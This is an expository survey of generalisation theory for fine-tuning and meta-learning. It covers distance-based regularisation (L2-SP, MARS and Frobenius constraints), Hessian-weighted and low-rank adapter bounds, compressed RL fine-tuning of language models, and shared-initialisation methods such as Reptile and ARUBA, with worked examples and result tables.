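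A quadratic approximation shows where the penalty acts. Let w* minimise the training loss alone, and let λ be the curvature of the loss along one eigenvector of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Along that direction the penalised solution is

λ/(λ + α) · w* + α/(λ + α) · w⁰.

With α = 0.1, the weights move 99% of the way to w* along a direction of curvature 10, but only 1% of the way along one of curvature 0.001. Training therefore changes the weights in directions that the new data constrain strongly and leaves them near their pretrained values in the rest. Weight decay follows the same formula with zero in place of w⁰, so it removes the pretrained values in the directions that the new data barely constrain.

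In their 2018 experiments with residual networks, L2-SP raised accuracy over weight decay on every target task:

| Target task | Training images per class | Weight decay | L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 (scenes) | 80 | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 100 | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 30 | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 60 | 85.3% | 86.4% |

Doubling the Caltech data roughly halved the gain, as one would expect of a regulariser.

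The L2-SP penalty also preserved more of the network's accuracy on its original task. After fine-tuning on indoor scenes, accuracy on the original scene dataset fell by 5.3 points with L2-SP, compared with 24.1 points with weight decay. Li and colleagues also tried weighting each squared displacement by its Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the pretrained network's outputs are to that weight. This reduced the drop slightly, to 4.9 points, but did not help on the new task. Penalties on absolute instead of squared displacements did worse, because their gradient jumps at the pretrained weights, where training begins, and stochastic gradient descent handles that badly.

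### A bound with one radius per layer

Li and colleagues justified their penalty by analogy with shrinkage estimators in statistics. Gouk and colleagues instead derived a generalisation bound and then built a training rule from it. They measure a weight matrix by its maximum absolute row sum, or MARS norm,

‖W‖_∞ = max_k Σ_i |W_ki|,

which is the largest total of absolute incoming weights for any unit. Suppose W_j and W_j⁰ both have MARS norm at most M_j, and that fine-tuning moves layer j by at most D_j in the same norm. For K classes, d input coordinates of size at most R, 1-Lipschitz activations and a ρ-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

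( 4KρR √(ln 2d) / √n ) · ( ∏_j 2M_j ) · ( Σ_j D_j/M_j ) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof is a peeling argument with one extra step, which splits each row of weights at each layer into the pretrained row plus a change. The change contributes a term proportional to D_j. The pretrained row is fixed, so the supremum does not range over it, and the argument can pass to the layer below. The term left at the bottom averages to zero, as the term from the centre w₀ did for linear predictors.

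The first term vanishes if every D_j is zero, whereas the bound for deep linear networks stayed at 1,024 for a ball of radius zero. Halving all the radii also halves the first term when the M_j are fixed, which is the reason for treating the radii as training settings.

The width H does not appear in the formula, but it can still affect the bound through M_j. In the 1024 by 1024 random matrix of the earlier examples, the absolute weights in a typical row sum to about 25, and this sum grows like √H. For ten such layers, the product of the 2M_j is about 10¹⁷. The theorem therefore does not give a width-independent guarantee for networks that start from random weights.

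### Why row sums suit convolutions

A convolutional layer written as a matrix has one row for each combination of output position and channel. Each kernel weight appears at most once in any row but is repeated in the rows for all the other positions. The MARS norm is computed from a single row, so it doesn't depend on the size of the image, whereas the Frobenius norm includes every copy of each weight and therefore grows with the image.

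If each of the nine weights in a 3 by 3 kernel changes by 0.01, the MARS distance is 0.09 for any image size. The Frobenius distance of the full matrix, ignoring the borders, is 0.96 for a 32 by 32 image and 6.7 for a 224 by 224 image. Gouk and colleagues also proved a Frobenius version of their theorem. It has an extra factor for each layer, the square root of the number of columns, which also grows with the resolution.

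### The projection step

The training rule gives each layer a maximum distance γ. After every step of the optimiser, a projection returns any layer that has left its ball. For the Frobenius norm, if Ŵ is the matrix after the step, the projected matrix is

W⁰ + (Ŵ − W⁰) / max(1, ‖Ŵ − W⁰‖_F/γ).

For the MARS norm, the same rescaling applies to each row separately, with the sum of absolute changes in place of the Frobenius norm.

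Suppose a layer has pretrained rows (1.0, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.8), and a gradient step takes them to (1.3, 0.0) and (−0.1, 0.9). The changes are (0.3, −0.5) and (0.1, 0.1), whose absolute sums are 0.8 and 0.2. With γ = 0.4, the MARS projection halves the first change and leaves the second alone, so the new rows are (1.15, 0.25) and (−0.1, 0.9). The Frobenius norm of the whole change is 0.6, so a Frobenius projection with the same γ multiplies both changes by 2/3, shrinking the second row's small change because the first row's change is too large.

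Rescaling a row does not give the nearest permitted point. For the first row, the nearest point is a change of (0.1, −0.3), whereas rescaling gives (0.15, −0.25). Finding the nearest point requires a sequential algorithm that runs poorly on graphics processors. Gouk and colleagues accepted rescaling because it takes less computation and still guarantees that the weights satisfy the constraint.

They tested these rules by fine-tuning ImageNet networks on seven datasets, using the Adam optimiser and five random seeds. All the pretrained layers shared one radius, and the new final layer had its own. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-101 on four of the datasets, and the average rank of each of the seven methods over all seven datasets, where 1 is best.

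| Method | Aircraft | Flowers | Pets | Caltech | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 51.8% | 76.7% | 84.2% | 75.3% | 6.71 |
| MARS penalty | 58.5% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 79.2% | 5.57 |
| DELTA (penalises changes in features) | 60.4% | 86.6% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 4.14 |
| L2-SP penalty | 60.2% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 79.9% | 4.00 |
| Label smoothing | 60.9% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 80.0% | 3.14 |
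| Euclidean constraint | 69.6% | 86.9% | 90.5% | 78.5% | 2.57 |
| MARS constraint | 72.0% | 87.4% | 89.2% | 79.1% | 1.86 |

Both constraints rank above all the penalties, and the MARS constraint was the most accurate method on four of the seven datasets. But the MARS penalty was barely better than no regularisation, and slightly worse on two datasets, so the choice of norm alone cannot explain the results. One likely reason the penalty is weak is that its gradient acts only on the row of each layer that has moved furthest. The gradient is also discontinuous at the starting point, like those of the absolute penalties that failed in 2018.

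The theorem motivated the method but does not guarantee anything about its results. When Gouk and colleagues evaluated the bounds on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the MARS version was orders of magnitude tighter than both the Frobenius version and Long and Sedghi's spectral bound. All three were still too loose to guarantee any level of test performance, or even to help choose between models.

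### Penalties and constraints are not equivalent

For linear models with a convex loss, penalising distance from the starting weights is equivalent to constraining it. Let φ(s) be the lowest training loss that any weights within squared distance s of the start can reach. Training with a penalty of strength α gives the s that minimises φ(s) + αs/2. Because the loss is convex in the weights, φ is convex too, so every radius small enough to affect the solution can be obtained with some α.

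The loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights. If φ falls steeply at some distance, perhaps because the network can first learn a useful new feature there, then gradually reducing α can make the best s jump over a range of radii that no value of α selects. A constraint can be set to any radius in that range.

Gouk and colleagues give another reason. The equivalence applies to stationary points, where the gradient of loss plus penalty is zero, but in practice people stop training when accuracy levels off. In their runs with the MARS penalty, this happened while the training loss was still falling. A network trained with projection satisfies its constraint after every step, whether or not it has converged. Many of its layers ended exactly on the boundary of their balls, whereas the penalty produced no such cut-off.

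This explains why a penalty does not fix the radius, but not why the penalty should be less accurate. For a quadratic loss and small steps, gradient descent from w⁰ moves outward towards the penalised solution, so stopping early leaves the weights closer to w⁰ than that solution is. Adam may matter more, because it rescales the combined gradient of loss and penalty separately for each weight. The L2-SP penalty then no longer pulls each weight back in proportion to its displacement. Li and colleagues had used gradient descent with momentum, which preserves that proportion.

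### A smaller gain on the same dataset

*Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (Li and Zhang, 2021) compared the L2-SP penalty and the Euclidean constraint again, using ResNet-101 on seven datasets. The penalty gave higher accuracy on five of them, though by only 0.04 points on one. Average accuracy across all seven was 81.9% without distance regularisation, 83.6% with the constraint and 84.1% with the penalty.

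Both studies fine-tuned the same architecture on Aircraft. The Euclidean constraint raised accuracy by 17.8 points in the experiments of Gouk and colleagues but by 0.9 points in those of Li and Zhang. The gains differ mainly because the unregularised networks reached 51.8% and 74.0% respectively, while the constrained ones reached 69.6% and 74.9%. Data augmentation may account for part of this difference, since Gouk and colleagues mention random crops and flips of the training images only for a separate comparison. In that comparison, which followed an older protocol, the MARS constraint and L2-SP were within half a point of each other on all three datasets.

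Gouk and colleagues suspect that the older protocol understates the differences, because ImageNet overlaps with some of its test sets, including Stanford Dogs. The overlap also breaks the theorem's assumption that the starting weights are independent of the sample. This fair objection also applies to two of Li and Zhang's datasets, but not obviously to Aircraft. Limiting distance helps when fine-tuning would otherwise overfit badly, but it is still unsettled whether a constraint does this better than a penalty.

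Li and Zhang's own proposal was to vary the radius with depth. They measured how far ordinary fine-tuning moves each layer of a ResNet-18, relative to the size of its pretrained weights. The top layers moved much farther than the bottom ones, which fits the usual view that early layers detect general features and later ones serve particular classes. With a single radius for all layers, only the top layers ever reach their limit. They therefore let the radius grow geometrically:

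‖W_j − W_j⁰‖_F ≤ D · s^(j−1), with s > 1.

Four blocks with D = 1 and s = 2 have radii 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the squared radii sum to 85, compared with 256 if every block had radius 8. The sum of squared radii multiplies the main term under the square root in the paper's PAC-Bayes bound, which adapts the 2017 noise argument to a prior centred on the pretrained weights. The full method averaged 84.9%, the highest in the paper's comparison. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the MARS norm gave comparable results, so the advantage of row sums did not carry over to this setting.

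The benefit is clearer when labels are noisy. Li and Zhang fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the indoor-scene data after replacing some of the labels with random ones. The Euclidean constraint raised test accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5% with 20% noise, and from 44.6% to 51.2% with 60% noise. This agrees with the finding that weights have to move farther to memorise random labels, so limiting the distance restricts memorising more than learning.

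### Weighting distance by curvature

Two fine-tuned networks can lie equally far from the start and differ greatly in how much the movement matters. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, weight each displacement by the curvature of the loss. Write v_j for the change in layer j as one long vector and H_j⁺ for the Hessian of the loss on a single example with respect to that layer, keeping only its positive eigenvalues. If the loss never exceeds C, their bound on the gap is roughly

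√(C/n) · Σ_j √( max v_jᵀ H_j⁺ v_j ),

where the maximum runs over all possible examples and a smaller term of order n^(−3/4) is left out.

To see where this comes from, suppose a single weight moved by v and the loss has curvature h there. Adding Gaussian noise of variance s raises the expected loss by about hs/2, while the PAC-Bayes divergence contributes v²/(2sn). The sum is smallest at s = |v|/√(hn), where it equals √(hv²/n). For a given v, the best noise variance is therefore smaller in directions where the loss is more sharply curved.

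Suppose a layer has two weights with curvatures 100 and 0.01, and they move by 0.1 and 10 respectively. The weighted sum vᵀHv is 2, and its square root is 1.4. A version that uses only the total distance and the sum of the curvatures gives about 100, because it must cover the case where the long move lies along the steep direction.

The best noise level depends on v, which comes from training, but a PAC-Bayes prior must not depend on the training sample. Ju and colleagues treat the optimal covariance as fixed in their proof outline, which needs more justification than the outline gives.

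They also evaluated several bounds on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR10:

| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Gouk and colleagues | 2 × 10⁶⁹ |
| Li and Zhang | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Long and Sedghi | 6 × 10¹³ |
| PAC-Bayes bound of 2017 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Ju and colleagues | 2.26 |

The bound that inspired the most accurate training rule in the 2020 comparison is the loosest here by more than forty orders of magnitude. Even 2.26 is vacuous as a bound on an error rate, which can't exceed 1, and Ju and colleagues computed the maximum over the training and test data together, so the value doesn't come from the training set alone. The bound is still useful for ranking methods, because the weighted distance correlated well with the measured gap across seven fine-tuning methods.

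The training algorithm combined a limit on each layer's Frobenius distance from its pretrained weights with a loss that corrects for noisy labels. It did not use the Hessian directly. On clip-art images with 41% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 78.0% with the corrected loss alone, 82.8% with the distance limit alone, and 83.3% with both, so the distance limit contributed most of the improvement.

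### Distance or number of trained directions

Fine-tuning can also be restricted by training fewer numbers, without any limit on how far they move. Freezing the early layers does this. So does low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now a standard way to fine-tune large language models. It keeps each pretrained matrix W⁰ fixed and trains an added product,

W = W⁰ + UV,

where U has r columns and V has r rows. For a 1024 by 1024 matrix and r = 1, this means 2,048 trained numbers instead of about a million. But nothing limits their size. Multiplying U by 1,000 moves the weights 1,000 times as far without using any additional directions. A Frobenius ball of radius 1 does the opposite: it permits movement along all million directions, but only a short way.

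In 2018, Li and colleagues compared limiting how far the weights move with limiting the directions in which they can move. They fine-tuned ResNet-101 on image tasks with different numbers of early layers frozen. Freezing considerably improved fine-tuning with weight decay, but however many layers were frozen, it performed worse than L2-SP with all layers free to move. Adding freezing to L2-SP helped little.

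Bounds for low-rank adapters depend on the number of directions. Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, study a variant that draws one of the two factors at random and freezes it. If q is the number of trained weights, the main term of their bound is

24 √(qA/n),

where A depends on depth and, logarithmically, on the size of the weights. Since q is proportional to the rank, the gap grows like √(r/n). The cap on the size of the trained entries appears only inside the logarithm in A, so allowing the adapter to move a thousand times farther changes the bound very little. The bound is also large in practice. For ten layers of width 1024 and rank 1, q is about 10,000, and even with A = 1 the main term falls below 1 only after nearly six million examples.

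Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA*, give bounds for several adapter designs in which the main term grows with the square root of the number of trained weights times the bits used for each. They also prove a bound that brings distance back. It adds to the pretrained model's own generalisation gap on the new task a term that, for 1-Lipschitz activations with σ(0) = 0, equals

2ρR [ ∏_j ( ‖W_j⁰‖₂ + ‖W_j − W_j⁰‖₂ ) − ∏_j ‖W_j⁰‖₂ ].

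This term is zero when the weights do not move, but it does not depend on n, so more data would not reduce it. For ten layers of spectral norm 2 that each move by 0.1, with ρ = R = 1, it is about 1,290. The adapter bounds are based on the alternative version of the theorem, which contains a similar term.

The generalisation gaps that Cadenhead and colleagues measured do not closely follow the count of trained weights either. When they fine-tuned a small vision transformer on the OfficeHome images, the gap was 0.49 with all weights free and 0.07 with LoRA, as expected from the count. But full fine-tuning had a smaller gap than LoRA for GPT-2 on text generation (0.165 against 0.193) and for a DeepSeek coding model (0.035 against 0.047). When they fine-tuned a larger vision transformer on CIFAR10, full fine-tuning had the smallest gap of all the methods and the worst test accuracy.

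### A guarantee for a fine-tuned language model

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtain non-vacuous bounds for a model with four billion weights by limiting the number of bits needed to describe how fine-tuning changes the weights. They consider training in which a language model writes answers and a program checks them, for instance by running tests on generated code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

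Suppose a fixed code describes the change in the weights in C bits. There are at most 2^C such changes, so a union bound over them adds only C ln 2 to the logarithm in the usual concentration inequality. The model also samples its answers at random, in a way that depends on its weights. To separate this randomness from the model, Zhu and colleagues use a standard trick: adding suitable random noise to the model's score for each possible next word-piece and choosing the highest total gives the same distribution as ordinary sampling. The noise does not depend on the weights, so each answer becomes a fixed function of prompt, noise and model. With n training prompts and k sampled answers to each, the expected reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

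average reward − (1 + 1/√k) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

This formula does not include distance. With 456,285 mathematics prompts and k = 64, a change that takes 5,000 bits to describe lowers the guarantee by about 7 percentage points. A million trained parameters at 2.3 bits each would lower it by about 149 points, making the guarantee vacuous.

Zhu and colleagues used three stages to reach a few thousand bits. They first trained a teacher, an ordinary rank-64 LoRA of the open model Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on the student's own answers. The student used TinyLoRA, which moves each matrix only along a few random combinations of directions taken from the singular vectors of its pretrained weights. Finally, they rounded each of the student's trained numbers to one of five levels. The bound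 depends only on the student, so the teacher could have any number of weights.

The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Unlike the values below 1 for two-class image networks, these guarantees show that the model learned something in training that carries over to new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts.

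The compression was essential, since an ordinary LoRA of rank 1 on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding. Training TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15 points on average. The result covers a model designed to be described in very few bits, and does not explain why the larger adapters that people normally train also generalise.

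## Learning a shared starting point from many tasks

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model, whatever data it was trained on, whereas meta-learning learns the starting weights from the tasks themselves. When the tasks' best weights lie near a common point, theorems for linear predictors with a convex loss show how much a good starting point helps and how many tasks are needed to find one.

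### Pulling every task towards one centre

Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization*, study predictors ⟨w, x⟩ with inputs of norm at most R. The loss is convex and ρ-Lipschitz in the prediction, like the absolute error or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩). Each task has its own best weight vector w*. The inner loop uses biased regularisation, with the same centre h for all tasks:

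average loss on the n examples + (λ/2) ‖w − h‖².

The algorithm starts at h and takes one gradient step on each example, with step size 1/(kλ) on example k. It returns w̄, the average of the weight vectors it has passed through.

Let g_k be the gradient of the loss on example k, without the penalty. Its length is at most ρR. With these step sizes the update simplifies to

w_{k+1} = h − (g_1 + … + g_k)/(kλ),

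so the weights never leave the ball of radius ρR/λ around h. The gradient of loss and penalty together therefore has length at most 2ρR. Because the penalty adds curvature λ in every direction, the telescoping argument for stochastic gradient descent gives a stronger result than before. The total regularised loss along the way exceeds the smallest total that any fixed vector achieves by at most

Σ_k (2ρR)²/(2kλ) ≤ 2ρ²R²(ln n + 1)/λ.

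That smallest total is no larger than the total for w*. Dividing by n and taking expectations, as in the earlier argument for a single pass through the data, gives

E L(w̄) − L(w*) ≤ (λ/2) ‖w* − h‖² + 2ρ²R²(ln n + 1)/(λn).

Now average over tasks and write Var_h² for half the mean squared distance of the tasks' best weights from h. The penalty term becomes λVar_h², and the best λ gives

excess transfer risk ≤ 2Rρ · Var_h · √(2(ln n + 1)/n),

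where the excess is the transfer risk minus the average of L(w*).

The best centre in this bound is the mean m of the tasks' best weights. Expanding the square around m gives

Var_h² = Var_m² + ½ ‖h − m‖²,

because the cross term averages to zero.

Suppose m has norm 10, the mean squared distance of the tasks from m is 1, n = 100 and R = ρ = 1. Then Var_m² = 0.5 and the bound is about 0.47. With the centre at zero, Var_0² = 50.5 and the bound is about 4.76, which is useless for classification with the hinge loss because the zero vector has a loss of 1. Learning each task alone would take about 200 times as many examples to bring the bound down to 0.47, or about 100 times as many if we ignore the logarithm.

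Whether a centre h beats zero in this bound depends only on the distances, not on n. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) finds something similar for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared penalty, when the centre is the solution of a single source task. It shows that pulling towards that solution helps if and only if the two tasks are aligned closely enough to outweigh the bias and noise in the source solution. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, collecting more data for the new task does not change whether the pull helps.

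### The cost of finding the centre

The meta-learner has to estimate m from T earlier tasks. Denevi and colleagues do this by gradient descent on the smallest regularised training loss of each task, treated as a function of h. This function is convex, which is unusual in meta-learning. Its gradient is λ(h − w_h), where w_h is the regularised solution, so a step of size γ gives

h ← h + γλ (w_h − h).

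The centre thus moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each task's solution. In practice Denevi and colleagues use the last weight vector from the inner loop instead of the exact w_h, which requires no extra computation. They start at zero and average the centres over all T tasks. The expected excess transfer risk is then at most

4Rρ · Var_m · √((ln n + 1)/n) + Rρ‖m‖ · √( (2/T)(1 + 4(ln n + 1)/n) ).

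In the example above, this is about 0.67 + 15.6/√T. It falls below 4.76, the bound for a centre at zero, once there are 15 tasks. The second term, which comes from estimating the centre, remains the larger one until about 550 tasks, and more examples per task hardly reduce it.

The theorem also holds with any fixed vector in place of m. Choosing zero removes the term for estimating m and recovers the bound for learning each task alone, up to a constant, so Denevi and colleagues conclude that unrelated tasks do no harm. However, this choice also makes the theorem's step size zero, so the protection depends on tuning the step size. Setting the step size requires knowing ‖m‖, and setting λ requires knowing Var_m. *Online Parameter-Free Learning of Multiple Low Variance Tasks* (2020) removes the need to know either quantity by writing the centre, and each task's displacement from it, as a size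 times a direction and learning the size and direction separately.

In *Learning To Learn Around A Common Mean*, Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues (2018) had earlier studied the squared-error case, ridge regression around h. The solution is a linear function of h plus a constant, so the transfer risk is quadratic in h and finding the best centre is itself a least-squares problem. If the average task vector does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, the excess risk over the best centre falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T, even when n stays fixed. However, the bound grows with the input dimension.

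They also considered splitting each task's examples, using r of them to train the inner loop and the rest to measure its error, as MAML does. In this setting their bound is smallest at r = 0. The inner loop then returns h unchanged, so the outer loop looks for the single vector with the lowest average error over all tasks. An experiment gave the same result. In another experiment, which used two clusters of tasks with different input distributions, the best r was an intermediate value.

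Experiments in 2018 and 2019 compared learning a shared centre with learning each task separately. Each synthetic task in 2019 had 30 weights, with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and only ten examples. These tasks suit the method by construction, since Var_0 is about four times Var_m if the standard deviation applies to each weight. A less artificial test used a survey in which 180 people rated 20 computers by 13 characteristics. Each person was a task with eight training examples, and the learned centre predicted ratings better than separate learning did. The 2018 method quickly overtook separate learning on the School dataset, a standard collection of 139 regression tasks.

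### Why starting at a point regularises towards it

Ordinary gradient descent has no penalty, yet it obeys almost the same theory. Suppose the loss on example i is linear in the weights, ⟨g_i, w⟩. Starting at φ with step size η, gradient descent reaches

w = φ − η(g_1 + … + g_i)

after i steps. Setting the gradient of

‖w − φ‖²/(2η) + ⟨g_1 + … + g_i, w⟩

to zero gives the same vector. So every point on the path, and not just the one after a single MAML step, is an exact solution of biased regularisation towards φ.

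When the loss is convex but curved, the two methods follow different paths but still share a guarantee. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the loss at w_i exceeds the loss at any other w by at most ⟨g_i, w_i − w⟩, and any bound for linear losses carries over. Khodak and colleagues use this to analyse initialisation and regularisation together.

They measure performance by regret. On one task, this is the total loss of the weights w_1, …, w_n as the learner meets the examples one by one, minus the total loss of w_t*, which here means the best fixed weights for the examples of task t. By the telescoping argument, gradient descent from φ has regret at most

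‖w_t* − φ‖²/(2η) + ηρ²R²n/2.

If the mean squared distance of the w_t* from φ is V², the step size η = V/(ρR√n) makes the average at most ρRV√n. The same calculation, with distances measured to the best weights for the whole distribution, bounds the excess transfer risk by ρRV/√n. In the worked example this bound is 0.1 instead of 0.47, so most of the earlier bound came from the method of proof. Without any training, the centre has an excess risk of at most ρRV, and training on n examples divides this bound by √n.

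Khodak and colleagues average the regret over tasks, with a different w_t* for each:

task-averaged regret = (1/T) Σ_t ( total loss on task t − total loss of w_t* on task t ).

This cannot fall to zero as T grows, because every new task has something new to learn. Suppose the outer loop starts each task at the mean of the previous w_t*. The squared distances ‖w_t* − φ‖² are strongly convex in φ, so the running mean is nearly as good as the best fixed starting point. Its disadvantage adds up to order ln T, which is (ln T)/T per task. If D* is the largest distance between any two of the w_t*, the task-averaged regret is at most of order

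ρR · D* · √n

once T is large. Learning each task alone gives the same formula with the diameter D of the whole permitted set in place of D*. The method doesn't need to know D* in advance. It begins with a small guess and multiplies it by a constant factor whenever a task turns out to lie farther away.

A matching lower bound shows that, under this assumption, meta-learning can do little more than replace D by D* in the regret bound, and the dependence on n stays the same. In three or more dimensions, an adversary can choose convex losses whose best weights all lie in a ball of diameter D* and still force any learner to have a task-averaged regret of at least ρRD*√n/4.

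Khodak and colleagues point out that a simpler method, starting each task at the previous task's best weights, is worse than starting at the mean by only a constant factor. For independent tasks, the average squared distance between two solutions is twice the average squared distance from a solution to the mean, so the factor is about √2. But in their 2019 experiments, the difference was clear when tasks had few examples.

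### Reptile as gradient descent on distance

Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced a simpler alternative to MAML called Reptile. It repeats three steps:

1. Pick a task at random.
2. Run k steps of gradient descent on it from φ, reaching weights w̃.
3. Move the starting point a fraction ε of the way there: φ ← φ + ε(w̃ − φ).

One way to derive Reptile's update is to minimise the squared distance from φ to each task's solutions. Many weight vectors may solve task t equally well, so let P_t(φ) be the one nearest to φ. The gradient of half the squared distance from φ to P_t(φ) is φ − P_t(φ), so a gradient step of size ε gives φ ← φ + ε(P_t(φ) − φ). Nobody can compute P_t(φ) for a network, so Reptile uses w̃ instead. Nichol and colleagues call this argument informal and put more trust in a second one, based on a Taylor expansion.

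With k = 1, Reptile is ordinary training on the average loss of all tasks. With k > 1 steps of size η, the expansion of the expected movement also contains a term that increases the inner product between gradients from different batches of the same task. The coefficient of this term is η(k − 1)/2 times that of the average gradient. When the inner product is positive, a small gradient step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other. The expansion is valid only when ηk is small.

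Khodak and colleagues prove the distance argument for convex losses. Reptile is the case of their method in which both loops use gradient descent, with ½‖w̃ − φ‖² as the outer loss. If the outer step size is ε = 1/t at task t, the starting point is the mean of the earlier solutions. A constant ε gives a weighted mean in which recent tasks count more. The outer update of Denevi and colleagues has the same form, with ε = γλ.

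The theorem needs one more assumption when w̃ only approximates the best weights. A convex loss can be nearly flat around its minimum, so w̃ can have almost the lowest loss and still be far from w_t*. Khodak and colleagues therefore assume that the loss rises at least quadratically with distance from the minimum. Under this assumption, the error from using w̃ becomes negligible compared with √n as n grows.

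The convex theory was tested on 812 text-classification tasks. In each task, logistic regression had to decide which of four Wikipedia pages a sentence came from. With 32 examples per class, the tasks' best weights lay within a set of radius 0.32, compared with a radius of 1 for the ball of permitted weights. The method set its step size from the measured spread of the tasks. Compared with a first-order version of MAML with tuned step sizes, it was slightly more accurate with eight or more examples and slightly less accurate with fewer than four.

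The theorem gives no guarantee for deep networks, but it suggests that a better estimate of each task's solution should give a better starting point. In the 2019 experiments with Reptile, using more examples per training task improved accuracy on new tasks, even though the number of examples per new task stayed the same. More inner steps helped on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, taking more than eight reduced accuracy, perhaps because the inner loop overfitted each task.

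Reptile is still in use. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) uses it to find accounts that one person runs under several names, because it performs about as well as MAML with less computation.

### Learning the step size too

The distance D* is sensitive to outliers. Suppose 99 tasks have solutions at distance 1 from their common mean and one has a solution at distance 50. Then D* is about 50, but the root-mean-square distance V from the overall mean is only about 5. Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019) replace D* with V in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*, and their method also learns the step size from the tasks.

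Their method, ARUBA, treats the regret bound itself as the loss of the outer loop. After task t, the expression ‖w_t* − φ‖²/(2η) + ηρ²R²n/2 is a known function of φ and η, so the outer loop can use it to improve both. The task-averaged regret then approaches order ρRV√n without anyone supplying V. If the step size is set using V, the expected loss on a new task exceeds the best possible by, up to logarithms, order

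V/√n + 1/√(nT) + 1/T.

The part of the bound due to learning the centre therefore shrinks as either n or T grows, whereas in the 2019 bound of Denevi and colleagues it shrinks only as T grows. The two results are not fully comparable, because V here describes the best weights for each sample, which also vary with the sample's noise. A further version covers tasks whose centre drifts over time, and its bound has an extra term that depends on the total distance the centre travels.

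ARUBA can also give each weight its own step size. For weight j, the square of this step size is roughly

(sum over past tasks of the squared distance that weight j moved) / (sum of its squared gradients).

A weight that ends every task near its starting value gets a small step, so a noisy gradient on a new task barely changes it. In a convolutional network on Mini-ImageNet, the upper layers got larger steps than the lower ones. This matches Li and Zhang's later finding that fine-tuning moves the top layers farthest.

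The table shows the 2019 accuracies for tasks with one or five examples per class. The Omniglot tasks have 20 classes and the Mini-ImageNet tasks have five.

| Method | Omniglot, 1 example | Omniglot, 5 examples | Mini-ImageNet, 1 example | Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order MAML | 89.4% | 97.9% | 48.1% | 63.2% |
| Reptile with Adam | 89.4% | 97.1% | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Reptile with ARUBA | 86.7% | 96.6% | 50.7% | 65.7% |
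| Same, still adapting steps on the new task | 89.7% | 97.5% | 50.4% | 65.9% |
| Full MAML | 95.8% | 98.9% | 48.7% | 63.1% |

On Mini-ImageNet, the three versions of Reptile differ by about as much as the reported uncertainty, so the learned step sizes do not clearly improve accuracy over Adam. Khodak and colleagues also found no benefit for MAML with several inner steps. The learned step sizes do need less tuning, which matters in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a server. In the usual method, each device trains its own copy and the server averages the results, which is Reptile with devices as tasks. On text from Shakespeare's plays divided among about a thousand users, ARUBA matched a version with a tuned step-size schedule.

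### Tasks without a common centre

All these guarantees weaken when the tasks' best weights are far apart. Suppose there are two equally common clusters of tasks, each with mean squared spread 1, whose centres each lie 10 from the midpoint between them. The best single starting point is that midpoint, and the 2019 bound for n = 100 is again 4.76, whereas using each cluster's own centre would give 0.47. Denevi, Pontil and Ciliberto (2020), in *The Advantage of Conditional Meta-Learning for Biased Regularization and Fine Tuning*, address this by letting the centre depend on information about the task. Another option is to replace the single point with a distribution over weights.

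The solutions to related tasks need not cluster together. In *A Sample Complexity Separation between Non-Convex and Convex Meta-Learning*, Saunshi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider two tasks with best weights w* and −w*. Inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, and labels are ±⟨w*, x⟩ plus noise of the same size as the signal. A learner that knew the direction of w* would need to estimate only one number. But the mean of the two solutions is zero, so a learned centre does not help.

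With squared error and gradient descent from a starting point h, a non-zero h does not reduce the average error over the two tasks, w* and −w*. The trained weights are a linear function of the labels and of h, so the cross terms between h and ±w* cancel in the average, and a non-zero h only adds a squared term. Saunshi and colleagues prove that reaching an excess error ε takes at least order d‖w*‖²/ε examples from every starting point, even after infinitely many training tasks. Neither early stopping nor a penalty on the weights helps.

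A network with two linear layers, ⟨w, Ax⟩, can express the same functions as a single linear layer, but Reptile succeeds on it. Let w* have length 1, and start with A = κI for a small κ > 0 and w = 0. Training then changes only how much A stretches the direction of w*, from a factor κ to a factor a, and w is always b times w*. One task requires ab = 1 and the other requires ab = −1. From a = 0.1 and b = 0, gradient descent ends near a = 1, b = 1 on the first task and near a = 1, b = −1 on the second. Both tasks increase a, so averaging over them also increases a, while b stays near zero.

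As a grows, the tasks acquire a common centre after all. With A fixed, the best top layers are w*/a and −w*/a, and both approach zero. The linear bound BR/√n shows the gain, provided we measure R on the features Ax. The product of the distance 1/a and the typical feature length is

√(1 + κ²(d − 1)/a²).

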